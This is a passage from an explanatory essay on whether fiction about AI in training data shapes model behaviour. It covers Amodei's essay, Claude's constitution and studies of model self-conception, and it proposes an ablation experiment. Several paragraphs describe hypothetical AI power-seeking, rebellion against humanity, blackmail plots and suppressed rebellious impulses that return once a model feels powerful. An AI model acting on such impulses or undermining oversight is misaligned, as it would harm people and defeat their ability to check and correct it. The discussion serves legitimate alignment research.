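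If later experiments did show a serious danger, the AI Futures Project team thought companies should filter their training data or add good examples, which would be much easier than asking the whole world to stop discussing AI. They also hoped the issue would never matter. They wrote that relying on a superintelligence's reading to make it safe would be like getting into a self-driving car that chooses its destination from the sum of all human text, and then begging people not to mention Death Valley.

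### Amodei's essay and Claude's constitution

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the possibility more seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that models learn from many stories in which AIs rebel against humanity, and that these stories could shape models' expectations about their own behaviour in a way that makes them rebel. He also listed other odd routes to disaster, such as a model deciding that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals, or concluding that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat all the other players.

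Amodei offered these as possibilities and used them to argue against the view that training will inevitably make a powerful AI seek power. He thought that models have inherited a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they were trained on, and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. Even seeking power might be part of a personality that came from fiction or from pretraining generally. He compared it to people who enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve.

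This danger differs from the one Bostrom described. Bostrom's sand-counting machine seeks power because power helps it count, and it would work this out whatever text it was trained on. Amodei's mastermind seeks power because that is how such characters behave. Choosing better training text might therefore prevent the mastermind's behavior, but not the sand-counter's. The same model could pose both dangers, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

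Anthropic tries to address fictional AI directly in Claude's constitution. It tells Claude that it is "not the robotic AI of science fiction", nor a digital human, and that it doesn't need to see itself through any earlier idea of AI. Anthropic adds that past and present fears about AI don't necessarily apply to Claude, and that Claude may have the chance to prove them wrong.

However, Anthropic also warns in the document that training may have given Claude mistaken beliefs or flawed values without its knowledge, and so asks Claude not to undermine human oversight. This is sensible, because a model that was sure it had nothing in common with HAL would have less reason to let people check it for flaws.

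Nobody has shown how much the passage about science fiction contributes. Kutasov and colleagues tested documents about the constitution as a whole. They also noticed that models trained on these documents answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and that this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Apparently, a model can learn a lot about its intended character without fully adopting it.

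### No superintelligence to imitate

Vinge's difficulty may matter more as models become more capable. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a warning from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, that misaligned characters could become a far worse problem once models start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs. Their training data is fairly mild about ordinary assistants but appears to be much more negative about superhuman machines.

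Most of the text about superintelligence in a model's training data came from storytellers or from people warning about it. A model that learned from this text how a superintelligence behaves would learn only what human authors could imagine, including AIs that hold grudges, make speeches and get into fights that people can win.

*I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, an online essay, mentions the idea that a superintelligent model would have nothing to copy and so would end up with essentially random goals. The essayist doubts that a model will notice it has become superintelligent and then try to work out what a superintelligence would do next. The essayist is more worried about a character that has learned to suppress its rebellious impulses, which might return when the model believes it is powerful enough not to care what people think.

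This is the most direct way the difficulty of depicting superior minds could affect how an AI behaves, but it is untested. We can't infer from a model that struggles with multiple-choice questions how a superintelligence would respond to the text it was trained on.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies removed fiction about AI while keeping the safety literature. A team could do this by training four versions of a model: one on all the data, one without the AI fiction, one without the writing about AI safety, and one without either. Comparing the first two would show the fiction's effect when the safety literature is present, and comparing the last two would show its effect when that literature is absent.

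The researchers should replace the missing novels and scripts with stories of similar length and quality that have no AIs in them. Otherwise the second model would also be trained on less drama, fewer villains and less dialogue, any of which might affect its behaviour. All four versions would then need the same post-training, including practice at working as agents. They would also need tests that look less like thrillers.

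Deciding what counts as fiction would be hard. *AI 2027* is a story written as a forecast, and Sable appears in a work of argument. A review that retells the plot of *The Terminator* is non-fiction, and so is a newspaper article complaining about how often the film is mentioned. A strict filter would remove much of the safety literature along with the films, while a loose one would leave thousands of references to Skynet.

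Money is less of an obstacle, at least on a small scale. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models at about $35,000. Training each of the four versions three times, enough for a rough idea of how much results vary by chance, would cost about $420,000. Models that small couldn't carry out a blackmail plot, so the team could only ask them what they would do, unless a company was willing to repeat the experiment on a larger model.

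Even a clear result would not show whether the difficulty of depicting superintelligence had an effect. To test that, researchers could use the same comparison as for film audiences, training one model on stories in which a hateful machine loses a war and another on stories in which an indifferent machine wins before anyone notices.
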